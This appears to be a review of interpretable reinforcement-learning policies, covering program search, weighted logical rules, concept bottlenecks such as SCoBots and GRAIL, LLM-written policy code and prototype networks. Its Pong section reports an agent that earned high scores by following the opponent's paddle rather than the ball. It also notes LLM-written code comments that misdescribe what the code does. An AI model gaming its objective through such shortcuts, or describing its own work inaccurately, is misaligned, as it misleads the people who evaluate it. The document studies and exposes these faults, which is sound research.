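RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the last five readings rose in equal steps from 0.392 to 0.400. With the car on the centre line, the three terms are 0.159, 0.002 and −0.098, so the acceleration is about 0.063. With the car off the line, the first term is zero and the total is about −0.097, so the program stops accelerating the car. A reader can also see that the program does not use 27 of the 29 sensors.

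The search begins with a neural network that has already learned to drive:

1. Drive a lap with the network and record the sensor histories and its actions.
2. List programs similar in structure to the current one, shorter ones first, and fit their numbers so that their actions match the network's. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, does the fitting.
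3. Drive a lap with the best match, look up what the network would have done at each point, and add these examples to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 comes from DAgger, and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the whole method as imitation learning through DAgger. Verma and colleagues distinguish their method from imitation learning because they use the network only to guide the search and judge the resulting programs by reward. Searching directly for high reward is difficult because the reward for a whole lap changes erratically from one program to the next. On the easier of two tracks, direct search produced a program that took 127 seconds per lap, compared with 62 seconds with the network's guidance. Within its twelve-hour limit, direct search found no program that could finish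 the harder track. Searches without the sketch, or without step 3, failed on both tracks.

The programs were 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but they steered more smoothly. They also finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. These results don't show that programs as such transfer better, because a network that read only a few sensors and drove as cautiously might have finished too.

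In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), Hu, Zhang and Baier search without a neural guide for programs that assign factory jobs to machines. They change the structure of a program at random, fit its numbers by Bayesian optimisation, and keep the version that produces the shortest schedules. One of the resulting programs chooses between three rules of thumb that factories already use, such as taking the job with the most work remaining. It chooses using two weighted sums of five named quantities, including the share of machines that are free.

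### Gradient descent on programs

Searches of this kind discard most of the experience they collect, because they reduce each trial run to a score. In *DiPRL* (2026), Hu, Zhang and Baier use that experience to train a program by gradient descent. Their language has one construction, "if condition then action, else …", where the else branch is either an action or another such statement. A program is therefore a chain of tests, each of which checks whether a weighted sum of the state's features is above zero.

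During training, the policy is a mixture of programs of different lengths:

π(a | s) = p₁π₁(a | s) + p₂π₂(a | s) + …

Here p₁ is the current probability of the shortest program, and π₁(a | s) is the probability that this program takes action a in state s. The conditions are soft, like the questions in a soft tree, so gradient descent can adjust both the weights inside the conditions and the probabilities of the program lengths.

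The difficulty comes at the end, when one program has to replace the mixture. An earlier method, π-PRL, simply kept the likeliest program. On a task where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, its average reward fell from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224. DiPRL prevents much of this loss by penalising the entropy of the mixture while it trains:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

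The entropy, H, is high when the probability is spread out and zero when one program has all of it. If three lengths have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is about 1.03, and keeping only the most likely program discards half of the mixture. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H is about 0.11 and 2% is discarded. Hu and colleagues prove that the discarded share is never more than H. The penalty grows automatically while H is above a small target, which leaves time for exploration before the mixture settles. In the maze, the final program scored 220.

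The proof covers the choice of program but not the softness of the conditions. On a hurdling task, π-PRL's reward dropped from 250 to −849 even though its mixture had almost no entropy left. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the switch to hard thresholds. DiPRL did not have this drop and reached a reward of 724. It also scored 0.95 on a task with a key and a locked door, close to a neural network's 0.97, and 260 on lunar landing, compared with the network's 283.

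For cart-pole, DiPRL found a program with a single test that balances the pole for all 500 steps:

if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × turning speed > 0, push left; otherwise push right

If the other three quantities are zero, the program pushes left only when the pole leans more than about 1.4 degrees to the left. Surprisingly, the sign on the cart's position makes the program favour pushing right more strongly the farther right the cart already is. Pushing right tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to stay under it.

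### Logical rules with weights

A logical rule consists of a conclusion and the conditions for it. In Krishnan and colleagues' rule for the chess tactic called a fork, a move is a fork if the moved piece then attacks two different squares that hold opposing pieces. The squares are variables, so one rule covers forks anywhere on the board.

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, built a system called NUDGE that gives such rules weights and learns the weights from reward. One of their test games is GetOut, where the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One rule for moving right is:

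go right if X is the agent, Y is a key, X does not have the key, and Y is to the right of X

Ordinary logic makes each condition true or false. NUDGE gives it a truth value between 0 and 1, which it calculates from a list of the objects on screen. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this leads to an action:

1. The agent and the key are certain to be what they are, so the first two conditions have the value 1. "Does not have the key" has the value 0.95, and "is to the right of" has 0.9.
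2. Multiplying the four values gives 0.855 for the conditions together.
3. The rule's learned weight is 0.8, which brings its contribution down to about 0.68.
4. Another rule, for going right to the door, contributes 0.04. NUDGE combines the two with a smooth version of the maximum, γ log(e^(0.68/γ) + e^(0.04/γ)). With γ at 0.1, the score for going right stays at about 0.68.
5. Suppose jumping scores 0.18 and going left 0.08. NUDGE raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 46% for right, 28% for jumping and 25% for left.

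Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. The gradients also show how strongly each condition affects the action in a particular state. In one state where the agent went right, the conditions with large gradients included that the agent did not have the key and that the key was to its right.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so NUDGE uses a trained network to choose candidate rules. It starts from short rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose actions best match the network's. After choosing the rules, it learns their weights.

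A NUDGE policy depends on the weights of its rules as much as on their wording, so someone who reads only the rules could badly misjudge it. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules but set every weight to 1, the score dropped to 0.51, about the same as random play.

NUDGE's rules could also be reused in changed games. In a larger GetOut with five enemies, it scored 3.60 without retraining, while a neural agent scored −20.88. In another game, a fish must eat smaller fish and dodge bigger ones. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game so that colour determined which fish were safe, replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the rules, and scored 3.26. The neural network, which could not be edited in this way, scored −0.37. This ease of editing is an advantage, but it depends on someone having defined the right relations.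 NUDGE cannot learn a rule about a relation that its designers did not define, and in its two Atari tests experts also supplied the candidate rules.

### Memory as a small set of states

NUDGE's rules use only the current state, and the racing programs store only a fixed number of readings. A finite-state machine can keep information for any number of steps. It is always in one of a few memory states, and that state and the current observation together determine the action and the next memory state.

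Suppose a robot has to touch the right-hand end of a corridor and come back. In the middle of the corridor its sensors give the same reading in both directions, so it has to remember which way it is going:

| Memory state | In the middle | At the right-hand end | At the left-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound | move right | move left, switch to returning | move right |
| Returning | move left | move left | stop |

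The table is the whole policy, including its memory. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past, could learn the same behaviour but would have no state labelled "returning".

Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) extracted finite state machines from trained recurrent networks in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They inserted small networks that convert the memory and the observations into a limited set of codes, and trained the combined network further. They then recorded which memory code followed each pair of memory and observation codes, and merged states that behaved alike. For Pong, three memory states and ten observation codes were enough to play perfectly. The codes have no names, so a person must work out what each state stands for by watching when the machine enters it. A network is still needed to convert each screen image into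 a code.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a policy in an ordinary programming language, with meaningful names and without a sketch. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, give a model the names, positions and velocities of the objects in a game, together with the available actions. They don't give it the game's rules or a demonstration. The process for Atari games is a loop:

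1. The model writes a Python function that takes the current state and returns an action.
2. The function plays one episode without any help from the model.
3. The model receives the function, a record of the play and the score, and writes a revised function.
4. After 20 episodes, the best function so far becomes the policy.

In one Pong run, an early function moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by eight points. The record showed that the paddle was arriving late. The model changed the target to the height the ball would reach five time steps later. It also halved the distance from the target at which the paddle stops. The next episode ended with a score of +18.

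In these games the model also sets the constants, such as the five steps. Simulated robots need continuous motor commands, and a separate method for them uses a numerical optimiser to set the constants. The model writes a list of 14 terms, such as the body's tilt and forward speed, and each motor's command is a weighted sum of these terms. The optimiser tries random changes to the weights and uses the returns to improve them. The model does not revise the terms after seeing the results. One of the robots, the half-cheetah, ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps with a policy of this kind.

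Ahmed and colleagues compared the Atari programs with several alternatives. ReAct uses a language model to choose every action. WorldCoder and PoE-World use language models to write a simulator of the game and then plan with it. PPO is a standard method for training a neural policy.

| Method | Budget per game | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | 20 episodes, with one model call for each | +18 |
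| ReAct | a cap on the text processed, with one model call per action | −17 |
| WorldCoder | 30 model calls to write the simulator | −19 |
| PoE-World | a 650-step human demonstration in addition to its own play | −17 |
| PPO, short training | 100,000 steps | below +18 |
| PPO, long training | 20 million steps | above +18 |

Code to Control produced its Pong program after seven model calls and 25,312 steps of play. It beat ReAct, WorldCoder and the short PPO runs on all six games. The long PPO runs did better than Code to Control on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, and worse on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

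Each score is the median, over three runs, of the best episode in each run, so it probably overstates how well a program plays on average. Comparing by steps also favors the language model, which was probably trained on text about Pong and receives objects with names like "ball" and "player", while PPO starts with no knowledge of the game. Revision was also unreliable, as 72% of episodes scored below the best program already found in the same run.

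The policy is the code, and the comments that the model adds to it can be plausible but inaccurate. In the Pong program, the comment for the case where no ball is visible describes holding the centre position, but the instruction below it does nothing, so the paddle stays wherever it is.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether programs for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes, still worked after changes to the game's physics, such as its gravity and drag. The programs worked without modification under four of the eight changes. For the rest, an optimiser adjusted only the programs' constants, which fully repaired three of five failures. It could not repair the programs for reversed gravity, because that change requires different logic.

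In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) found that code written by a language model can also outperform a language model that chooses each move itself. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively small model, write policies for 16 one-player text games, with up to 256 rounds of revision. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2 choosing moves with extended reasoning. However, GPT-5.2 scored higher in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. Lou and colleagues left out two-player games because playing them well often requires searching through an opponent's possible replies.

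### Readable rules over neural skills

Rules become numerous when they have to specify every movement. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, avoid this with a system called NEXUS, where rules choose a skill and a neural network carries it out. These are the rules for the submarine game Seaquest:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
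2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The agent reapplies the rules at every step. Each skill has its own reward, such as a point for every diver collected, and all the skills learn from the same play, including moments when another skill is in control. A language model drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the game's manual, and Emunds and colleagues then changed thresholds, priorities and several rewards. In a more flexible version of NEXUS, the rules only exclude skills that don't suit the situation, and a network chooses among the remaining skills by estimating the return of each.

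Emunds and colleagues measured the game score and progress towards the goal given in the game's manual (rescuing divers in Seaquest and climbing to the top platform in Kangaroo). They built NEXUS on the neural method PQN. BlendRL mixes logical rules with a neural policy.

| Policy | Seaquest score | Divers rescued | Kangaroo score | Level completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
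| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules and network | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

NEXUS made more progress than the plain networks in both Kangaroo and Seaquest. In Seaquest, the plain networks mostly shot at enemies. But NUDGE and BlendRL climbed further than NEXUS in Kangaroo, and BlendRL rescued more divers on average in Seaquest, though its results varied widely. Emunds and colleagues attribute these two systems' strength to the large amount of hand-written knowledge in their rules.

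When Emunds and colleagues removed all the enemies from Seaquest, PPO and PQN scored zero, while NEXUS with fixed rules rescued 41 divers. In Kangaroo, removing the enemies reduced NEXUS's level completion from 84% to 52%.

Crafter is an open-ended survival game where the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights, eats and drinks. NEXUS learned all five skills the language model proposed, while PQN concentrated on some of them. Removing the need to drink did not hurt NEXUS's performance. Emunds and colleagues wrote the skill rewards for this game by hand.

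With fixed rules, a reader can trace the choice of skill to exactly one rule and see the reward that trained the skill. But a network chooses the actions within each skill, so the reader can't see why the submarine moves left rather than right while rescuing a diver. The reward describes what the skill was meant to achieve, and the network may have learned something else. In the flexible version, a network also chooses between permitted skills, so that choice is opaque too. Fighting is always permitted in Seaquest, so the network makes this choice whenever any other skill is available. In Crafter, the skills are recurrent networks, which also have a memory whose contents are unlabelled.

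### Are long programs still readable?

Emunds and colleagues object that many supposedly interpretable policies are too long for anyone to understand. They reprint a set of Pong equations with dozens of terms and a Pong decision tree that runs to more than a page. NUDGE's policy for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions, and a person going through them in order needs about 24 checks per decision on average. The fixed rules in NEXUS have four conditions and need three checks.

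This comparison counts only the rules. NUDGE's 46 conditions cover aiming, dodging and steering, which NEXUS leaves to its networks. NEXUS's shorter policy is easier to read because it explains less. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this by claiming only to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill is for. That may be enough for a supervisor who wants to know what the agent is trying to do, but not for an engineer investigating a collision.

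Other researchers try to keep the whole policy short. When two racing programs had lap times within a second of each other, Verma and colleagues chose the one with fewer if statements. Delfosse and colleagues can delete rules with low weights after training. But shorter programs can perform worse. On Mountain Car, π-PRL's programs had an average depth of 1.3 and an average reward of −172, while DiPRL's had an average depth of 3.7 and an average reward of −111.

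A program's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is to follow. The cart-pole program fits on one line, but explaining how it treats the cart's position takes some physics. The scheduling program that Hu and colleagues found has only two tests, but a planner has to add up six numbers to work out the result of either one. The half-cheetah policy has 14 readable terms, but with six motors it has 84 weights. The Flappy Bird program is much longer than any of these, but it uses quantities such as the centre of the gap between two pipes, and a programmer can follow it line by line. Several of its tests lead to the same action whatever the result, so a reader could delete them without changing the policy.

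Researchers have done little to test whether people understand these policies. Verma and colleagues considered interpretability hard to demonstrate by experiment and relied on the form of the programs instead. The DiPRL and NEXUS teams both leave studies with human readers to future work. Krishnan and colleagues observe that researchers studying learned game strategies have focused far more on the algorithms than on whether players can understand the results.

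## Where do readable inputs come from when an agent sees only images?

A rule such as "move up if the ball is above the paddle" compares two heights. An Atari screen gives an agent only 33,600 coloured pixels, so something has to find the ball and the paddle before the rule can apply. Most of the Atari programs and rules in the previous sections skipped this step by starting from an object-centric state, which is a list of the objects in a scene with properties such as position and speed.

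### Finding the objects

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lists the objects in more than 40 Atari games. It records each object's category, position, size and colour, and sometimes its orientation or a value such as the oxygen left in a submarine.

One of the tool's two methods uses a colour filter to find objects on the screen, which works because Atari games draw most objects in a few fixed colours. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is the same orange as the score, so the method also checks position, since the paddle only appears in one region of the screen. The method can't find an object that is blinking or hidden behind another.

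The other method reads the 128 bytes of memory in the emulator, the program that runs the old game. Delfosse and colleagues worked out what the bytes mean by comparing them with the objects on screen, and by changing a byte and watching what moved. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours, and it keeps track of hidden objects. The agent doesn't have to find objects in the image, because the list of objects comes from the game's memory.

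Many published results depend on this kind of help. The two main concept-based agents discussed below, SCoBots and GRAIL, take their object lists from OCAtari. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* that NUDGE, the system of weighted logical rules, also relies on true object lists. The language models that wrote Atari programs received object lists too.

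Learning to find the objects from pixels is much harder. Delfosse and colleagues compared their memory method with SPACE and SPOC, two neural detectors that learn without labelled images. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. Over seven games, SPACE averaged 31.5 out of 100, SPOC averaged 77.3, and the memory method averaged 93.9. In Pong, SPACE scored 10.7. Many Atari objects are only a few pixels in size, so a network can easily miss them.

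Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured how much such errors lower an agent's score. They improved SPACE by also training it on how objects move between frames, then used its output in place of OCAtari's lists. In Pong, their best set of rules scored 14.4 with the learned detector and 15.0 with true objects. In Boxing, the best scores were 51.8 and 91.2. They did not train an agent on the detector's output in Skiing, where it mistook many trees for the player. Each score averages only five episodes, but the gap in Boxing is too large to be chance.

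Luo and colleagues had better results with INSIGHT, which learns its object descriptions from pixels. It matched a neural agent of the same architecture on nine Atari games. Readable inputs can therefore come from images, but a score earned with the emulator's object lists doesn't reflect the difficulty of identifying objects in images.

### Putting named quantities between image and action

Formally, a model with a concept bottleneck, or layer of human-named quantities, has two parts:

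c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, c is a list of k concept values, and y is the output. Since f receives only c, two images with the same concept values must produce the same output. A person can also change a concept value and see the resulting output. But g is usually a neural network, so the reader doesn't learn how it computes the values. A value can also carry more information than its concept's name suggests, a fault called concept leakage.

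Researchers first used concept bottlenecks mainly to classify images, with concepts that describe single objects, such as the colour of a bird's wing. An agent usually needs relations between objects as well. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore placed two bottlenecks in a row, in agents they call successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots:

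recent frames → objects → relations → action

1. The object layer lists each object's class, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. The relation layer applies fixed functions to the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. People write these functions, so their meaning is exact as long as the object list is right.
3. The action layer is a decision tree over the relations. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network on the relations by reinforcement learning, then distil it into a tree with VIPER.

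Suppose that in Pong the ball is 80 pixels from the top of the screen, was at 76 one step earlier, and the agent's paddle is at 95. The relation layer computes that the ball is 15 pixels above the paddle and moving down at 4 pixels per step. A tree could then test whether the ball is more than 3 pixels above the paddle and, if so, move the paddle up. In a real example from Skiing, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is greater than 15 pixels.

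Supplying the relations matters most for tree agents. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the tree agents got worse in six of nine games, while agents that kept the neural network got noticeably worse in only one. A network can work out the distance between two objects from their positions, but an ordinary tree can only approximate it.

With the full design, SCoBots did about as well as or better than a standard deep network on all nine games. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a poor detector by dropping 5% of objects and shifting positions by a few pixels at random. This noticeably hurt learning only in Kangaroo, but they tested the neural version of the agents, not the trees. An object list can also omit something the agent needs, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which is part of the background.

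### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The scores showed no sign of a problem. The SCoBot averaged a lead of 17.2 points per game and the deep network 16.4, while random play loses by 20.7.

Delfosse and colleagues then read the path that the SCoBot's tree took in one state. On that path, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball. This led them to examine how the opponent moves. The game programs it to follow the ball with a small delay, so its paddle and the ball are at almost the same height. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between these two heights was 99.6%.

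Following the opponent therefore earns almost the same score as following the ball. More test games would not have revealed the difference, because they would all have had the same opponent.

Saliency maps also failed to reveal that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. Maps for the deep networks highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seems sensible for playing Pong. They showed which parts of the screen mattered, but not how the agent used them.

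Delfosse and colleagues tested their reading of the tree by modifying the game. In one version the opponent still plays but is invisible, and in the other it stops moving after each return. Both the SCoBot and the deep network dropped to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible.

They corrected the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its object list before training, so that no relation could refer to it:

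| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Pong with an invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot with the opponent in its list | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent in its list | 17.5 | still able to play |

The ordinary score hardly changed, which confirms that the score can't be used to tell the two strategies apart. The corrected agent wins with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach, so it doesn't need to know where the opponent is. The agent also learned not to rely on the opponent when Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball.

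The evidence of dependence on the opponent is stronger for the SCoBot than for the deep network. The SCoBot's tree compares the paddles explicitly, so the dependence is visible in how it computes its actions. For the network, the evidence comes from its behavior when the opponent disappeared, but hiding a paddle also produces screens the network has never seen, which might affect its play for other reasons. The version with a motionless opponent is a useful second test because the paddle stays visible.

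It is less certain why the agents relied on the opponent rather than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on screen, which makes the opponent a more reliable cue. That would explain the network's behavior, but it may not explain the SCoBot's, because the SCoBot gets its objects from the emulator's memory, which can keep track of objects that blink.

Even with the concept layer, someone had to detect the fault by reading the tree, finding the comparison odd and knowing enough about Pong to see that the ball should matter more. Human guidance can also go wrong. In Boxing, removing concepts that seemed unimportant coincided with a drop in the score from 97.1 to 69.0.

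Delfosse and colleagues also used the concepts to write extra rewards. In Skiing, the game reports the number of missed gates only at the end, so neither the deep network nor the unguided SCoBot learned to ski properly. Both scored about −23,000, worse than random play. With a reward based on distance to the flags, the agent learned to stop between two of them and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, the agent scored about −6,500, compared with −4,336 for a human player. This gain came from human advice about skiing, which the named concepts made easy to write down, but a deep network could have received the same extra rewards.

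### Learning what "left of" means

SCoBots depend on people to choose and define the concepts. Some newer work tries to reduce that labour. *CDE* (2025) describes LICORICE, a system that uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to label concepts. *CDE* itself trains agents with automatically generated outlines of objects, which it treats as unreliable hints. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates choosing which concepts an agent should have.

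*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different difficulty, that a concept's useful meaning changes from game to game. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders between platforms, and being "left of the ladder" is useful only on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, a submarine counts as "left of a diver" at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to start steering well before reaching a flag, so "left of the flag" should apply while the flag is still some way down the slope.

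GRAIL keeps the names and rules fixed and learns what each relation means. A language model writes the rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between the objects, as fractions of the screen's width and height, and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. If the player is 40 pixels to the left of a ladder at the same height, on a screen 160 pixels wide, the inputs are −0.25 and 0, and the network for "left of" should return a value near 1.

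Reward alone can't guarantee this. If the networks for "left of" and "right of" swapped meanings, the agent might still find a way to earn points with them, a kind of fault called a reasoning shortcut. Shindo and colleagues therefore ask a language model to write an ordinary Python function for each relation, and use it as a rough guide. During training they compare the network with this function on a grid of 49 by 49 offsets and add a penalty for disagreement:

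total loss = usual loss + (1 − γt/T) × c × disagreement

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and c sets the penalty's strength. With γ at 1, the penalty shrinks to zero by the end of training, so the guide matters most early on, and training on the game can adjust the meaning later. At a grid point where the Python function returns 1, a network output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the disagreement before averaging, and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

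GRAIL learns the concepts in a simplified game without enemies, where only the rules choose actions. These were the average returns there:

| Source of the concepts' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Functions written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Functions written by GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Functions written by Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learning from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
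| GRAIL guided by GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL guided by Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model's functions nor reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, reward alone did almost as well as the experts, so a good return in that game isn't evidence that the concepts match their names.

Shindo and colleagues check the meanings with heatmaps. They place a ladder on the screen, compute the truth value of "left of the ladder" for every possible position of the player, and colour each position by that value. They then compare the heatmap with those for the experts' functions and the language models' functions. This check is unusually thorough because each concept depends on only two numbers, so one heatmap can show everything the network does.

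In Kangaroo, the heatmap for the learned concept "left of the ladder" mostly formed a horizontal band along the ladder's platform, as it should. In Skiing, the concept learned with Claude's guidance covered the area to the left of the flag and higher up the slope. But some heatmaps were wrong. "Left of the ladder" sometimes responded to a ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned the largest reward. These errors usually appeared when the penalty for disagreement was weak.

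A stronger penalty isn't always better, however. In Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals as its concepts moved away from the language model's functions. A change of meaning can therefore be a useful adaptation or a mistake, and someone has to look at the heatmap to decide which. The Kangaroo heatmaps come from the best training run, although Shindo and colleagues report similar patterns in the others.

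Another way to check a concept is to disrupt the agent's play whenever that concept is active. *Prism* (2026) did this with an agent that won every game against the Go program GnuGo, replacing its chosen move with a random legal one. Doing this for concept C16, which was active in 15.4% of states, cut the win rate to 51.8%. Doing it for each of 60 other concepts lowered the win rate by less than five percentage points. The experiment identifies C16 as important for winning, but a reader still has to work out what C16 stands for.

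In the full games, GRAIL adds a neural policy that sees the pixels:

π = β × π(neural) + (1 − β) × π(rules)

The neural policy's weight, β, depends on the situation. This policy influences the choice of action without going through the named concepts. If β is 0.8, the rules have a weight of only 0.2 in the action probabilities.

The results in the full games were mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL guided by Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the top of the screen only 0.79 times per episode. BlendRL, the system GRAIL extends, reached it 3.48 times with concepts written by experts. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return but never completed a full rescue of the divers, while GRAIL guided by GPT-4o averaged 1.05 full rescues per episode.

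### Choosing an action by comparison with examples

Some situations are easier to illustrate with examples than to define. A prototype policy compares the current state with prototypes, which are stored examples or learned vectors, and chooses an action based on which prototypes the state resembles.

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, built a policy of this kind called the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net. It wraps around an agent that has already learned its task. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation:

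1. The original agent's network turns the state into a list of numbers, z.
2. For each prototype, a small trained layer converts z into a form that can be compared with that prototype.
3. The similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the two and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. The score for each action is a weighted sum of the similarities to its prototypes.

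People choose the example states and set the weights. Training adjusts only the layers in step 2, until the wrapper's actions match the original agent's.

Take a racing car that approaches a left-hand bend. Suppose that its steering score depends on one example of a left turn and one of a right turn, that negative scores mean left, and that ε is 0.01. With invented distances, the decision looks like this:

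| Example state | d² | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.04 | 3.03 | −1 | −3.03 |
| Right turn | 4 | 0.22 | +1 | +0.22 |

The steering score is −2.81. If a final function squeezes scores into the range from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the result is about −0.99. The car turns sharply left because the network rates the current state as much more similar to the left-turn example than to the right-turn example.

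In Borzillo and colleagues' comparison, PW-Net scored 218.57 on Car Racing and the original agent scored 218.41. On Pong, PW-Net scored 10.72 and the original agent scored 11.94, and the two chose the same action in 89% of cases. The examples therefore explain the wrapper's decisions, but only approximately explain the original agent's.

### Choosing the examples automatically

Choosing examples by hand is feasible for a car but not for Humanoid Standup, a task in which a simulated body gets to its feet by means of 17 separate controls. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice:

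1. They run the original agent and store each state's z together with the action taken. If an action combines several controls, they label the state by the strongest one.
2. They train a small network that places states with the same action close together and keeps different actions apart. A second objective preserves the local shape of the data, so that neighbouring states stay neighbours.
3. During this training, each action acquires a proxy, a learned vector that represents its states.
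4. They replace each proxy with the nearest real state, which becomes the prototype for that action.
5. They fix these prototypes and train a PW-Net with them in the usual way.

Step 4 matters to the reader, because a real state can be displayed and a learned vector usually can't.

| Method | Car Racing | Pong | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic prototypes | 220.91 | 14.96 | 218.01 |
| PW-Net | 220.72 | 10.72 | 216.38 |
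| Cluster centres as prototypes | −1.56 | −19.47 | −423.41 |
| Original agent | 219.56 | 12.07 | 214.75 |

The choice of prototypes matters, since using cluster centres, a simple kind of average, ruined the policy in all three tasks. The advantage over PW-Net in Pong is less certain than it appears, because Vamshi and Yang copied PW-Net's Pong score from the earlier paper rather than rerunning it. Their labels also ignore the sign of a control, so pushing a joint forwards and pulling it backwards may count as the same action. In a test with people, human-chosen examples were slightly more popular for every driving action except acceleration.

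*This State Looks Like That* (2026) introduces ProtoSAC, an agent that learns the prototypes as part of itself, so it doesn't need to wrap an already trained agent. Each prototype represents a group of states and has its own range of likely actions. The agent mixes these ranges according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. ProtoSAC performed as well as SAC, the standard method it extends.

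### What does a similarity score leave unexplained?

A reader can't tell from a similarity score how two states are alike. The current state and the example of a left turn may share a bend in the road, a speed, a patch of grass or the position of the car on the screen. The network encodes all of these in z, and the reader sees only the final distance.

Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net interpretable by design, whereas Vamshi and Yang call it post-hoc. Both descriptions have some basis. If the wrapper controls the car, it computes the steering from its similarity scores, so changing a score changes the steering. But the original opaque network still does all the computation before the scores.

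*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an already trained agent without replacing it, and shows why appearance alone isn't enough to judge which states are similar. In the video game Super Mario, the agent jumps when it meets a pipe or a hole, though the two look quite different. ProtoX therefore learns visual similarity first, then adjusts it so that states can also count as similar when the agent treats them alike. A person who sees the pipe matched with the hole can guess that both are obstacles, but ProtoX doesn't give that reason.

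PW-Net has a similar problem. Its trained layers learn whatever distances reproduce the original agent's actions. A high similarity to the left-turn example may therefore mean little more than that the original agent would turn left in both states, which the reader can already see from the action.

Suppose someone wrapped a PW-Net around the deep Pong network that follows its opponent. When the agent moved up, the wrapper might display an example in which the ball and the opponent's paddle were both high. Both would also be high in the current state, so the example would look well chosen. The SCoBot's tree exposed the fault because it named the opponent's paddle. The PW-Net's example would contain the same paddle, but the reader could not tell from the similarity score to look at it instead of the ball.

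## Can an agent explain an action by the consequences it expects?

Decision trees, logical rules and prototypes link an action to the current state, not to its consequences. When a racing car swerves, they don't show whether the agent was avoiding a crash or taking a shorter line to the finish.

Many agents estimate the return they expect from each action, Q(s, a), and an agent that picks the action with the highest Q is choosing by expected consequences. This expectation is only a numerical estimate learned in training. Because Q is a single number, it doesn't explain the choice. If swerving has a Q of 5 and going straight has a Q of 4, a reader can tell which action the agent prefers but not why. Researchers have therefore split Q into parts that a person can read, such as kinds of reward, future states or time steps.

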